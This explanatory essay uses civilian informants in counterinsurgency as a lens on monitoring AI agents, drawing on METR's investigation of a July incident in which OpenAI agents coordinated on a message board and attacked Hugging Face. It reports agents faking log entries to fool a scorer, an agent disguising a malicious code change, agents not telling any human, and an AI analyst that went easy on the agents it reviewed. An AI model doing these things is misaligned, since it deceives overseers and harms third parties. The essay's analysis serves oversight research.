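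Idowu and colleagues warn that over-strict penalties could also discourage useful cooperation. OpenAI lets some agents delegate work to other agents in training. Hugging Face hosts spaces where agents coordinate through a shared message board, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that collaboration between agents is a trend in the industry. An agent trained to report every message board it found would mostly report legitimate work.

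### Training instead of grievance

A resident whose brother was wrongly detained for a week may stop talking to the garrison. There is no good evidence that an AI agent would stop reporting because a monitor wrongly stopped another copy of it, and most agents would never know it had happened. Agents' readiness to report comes mainly from training and instructions, so a developer who wants more reports can train for them. This is the biggest difference from the civilian case, because it removes the main reason to expect closer monitoring to reduce reporting.

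But agents can become less willing to report without resenting anyone. If developers penalise every mistaken report in training and don't reward correct ones enough, the next version of the model may learn not to report. It would learn from training what residents learn from their neighbours, that reporting brings trouble. Willingness to report could also fade over time, as constitutions did on Chassang's farms, where notes about seeds gradually displaced commitments to humans.

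Agents also seem to respond to what other agents are doing, as the reasoning about "peers doing it" suggests. Force can push residents towards the rebels, but these agents needed little more than a shared problem and many other agents to join. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took up assignments from strangers so readily.

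During training, developers can measure informing in a way that no police force can. They can put the same model into an invented situation thousands of times, with and without a misbehaving agent, and count how often it reports correctly and how often it accuses an innocent agent. Researchers studying a village can observe only what actually happened there, and have to use accidents of shelling or timing to guess what would have happened otherwise. But developers' results apply to real situations only if the invented ones resemble them. During a test, OpenAI's agents found possibilities that nobody had designed into the test and attacked a real company.

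### When every witness is a copy

An authority that relies on informants is more likely to get a report when more people could provide one, as long as each person decides independently. Ten residents who each have a 30 percent chance of reporting a bomb factory have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one report. Ten AI agents with the same individual odds have only a 30 percent chance if they are copies of one model and always decide alike. With five copies each of two unrelated models, the chance is 51 percent.

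The July incident suggests that this matters in practice. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 400 chance of telling a human, the chance of at least one report would have been 95 percent, yet none of them told anyone. METR found that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of a single research model, which OpenAI had not intended to release. Their silence is therefore closer to one decision repeated many times than to 1,200 separate decisions, and it is weak evidence about how other models would behave.

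The remaining 5 percent or so were instances of a model called GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers also used to read the transcripts. They warn that its analyses often favored whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's software under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst failed to describe this plainly as deceptive. A second analyst's review suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the message board.

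METR found no evidence that either analyst was deliberately misleading. But a reviewer who accepts the suspects' excuses does not provide an independent second test, and neither did the garrison's search for soldering irons. A developer could make the review more independent by using a different company's model or by having people read a random sample. Different models learn from much of the same text, so they may still share some blind spots.

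The similarity between copies of a model also has an advantage. If a developer discovers why one copy did not report a problem, it can correct all of them at once, which is not possible with the residents of a town.

### Complete records and limited attention

A company can record everything its AI agents read, write and do, including the reasoning they write out as they work, whereas a garrison can't go back over what residents said last month, let alone what they were thinking. For most of the July incident, outside researchers could trace a message on the board to the agent that sent it and read its reasoning for sending it. They estimated that they had records of a bit over 90 percent of the relevant activity, far more than police would expect to have when investigating a conspiracy of 700 people.

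But agents can tamper with records. The July agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they worked out how to make a log show one command while the computer ran another. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained such fake entries. Those METR found were all small tests and easy to spot, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents apparently had no interest in disguising their written reasoning. They may not have expected the scorer to read it, so monitors should not count on future agents being as candid.

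Companies also face fewer objections to reading all of their agents' logs. People who feel watched may stop acting freely, but agents have no settled claim to privacy, and developers usually welcome it when an agent behaves better because it expects someone to read its log. However, the logs also contain people's information. When an agent answers someone's email, their correspondence goes into its log, so monitoring the agent also means monitoring its user.

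When records are nearly complete, the main limit on monitoring is the attention available to review them. OpenAI had the transcripts but apparently still learned of the attack from its victim. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. That is roughly $300 each, though routine monitoring would involve much less work per transcript. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, more than the three researchers could check.

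Their search for agents that had considered telling a human flagged ten cases, of which between three and six were real, a precision of 30 to 60 percent. The other four to seven were false positives, or 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the transcripts. Another search found 96 transcripts with clear evidence of fake log entries but missed some others, including that of the agent that had started the message board. These results are weak evidence about the monitors that developers run every day, which look for other things among mostly harmless agents.

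To see what a rate like this would mean for routine work, suppose a company runs 20,000 agents a day, and its monitor flags half of the misbehaving ones and 0.5 percent of the rest. If two agents misbehave on an ordinary day, the monitor flags one of them and about 100 harmless ones, so about 1 percent of its flags are correct. The share is this low because misbehaving agents are rare, and the same low base rate problem defeats searches for terrorists.

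If 700 of the agents misbehave on the same day, the monitor flags 350 of them and about 97 harmless ones, so precision rises to 78 percent. A supervisor could notice the problem from the count alone, because flags would rise from about 100 to about 450. Terrorist sleepers give no such signal, since they are few and usually unconnected. The tendency of copies to misbehave together makes them poor informants, but it also makes their misbehavior easier to detect from the total number of flags.

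This helps less when an agent does something serious alone. Reviewers who have learned to expect 100 false alarms a day may only glance at the real one.

### The people around the agents

A mistaken stop usually does an AI agent little harm. The company can pause the agent, check the log and let it continue, whereas a person arrested by mistake may spend a week in a cell. Lower precision is therefore more acceptable in monitoring agents than in arresting people. Mistaken stops mainly burden the engineers who review the alarms and the people waiting for the agent's work.

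In the invented company, investigating the 100 daily false alarms at half an hour each would take 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for six or seven engineers. If each alarm also stopped an agent until somebody cleared it, 100 users a day would have their work delayed for no reason. The company could let agents continue while it investigated, but then a real offender could continue too.

Even a justified alarm can delay work. On 4 July, agents' heavy use of the software store caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, replaced the store with a clean copy and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. Late on 8 July, agents set up the incident's main message board. The pause was reasonable but did not go far enough. If the alarm had been false, the engineers would have lost the same time for nothing and would have had reason to resist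 the next pause.

People who lose patience with an AI monitor can get it switched off, unlike residents of a garrison town. OpenAI's classifiers for blocking dangerous hacking got in the way of METR's researchers, who were reading about hacking in order to investigate it, so OpenAI gave them a version without the classifiers. OpenAI had also turned the classifiers off for the original tests, which required agents to attack software. Both exemptions had good reasons, but the second also removed a check on the agents that needed it most. METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of those agents' actions against Hugging Face.

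Engineers and users are the closest thing to civilians in this comparison because they can choose whether to report what they notice, such as a system slowing down for no obvious reason or an agent doing something nobody asked for. If an engineer's last three reports each froze a colleague's project for two days and turned out to be false alarms, she may not make a fourth. A customer may hesitate to report an agent's strange action if the company responds by reading through all his files. Developers can train their agents to keep reporting despite false alarms, but they have to persuade engineers and users to do the same.
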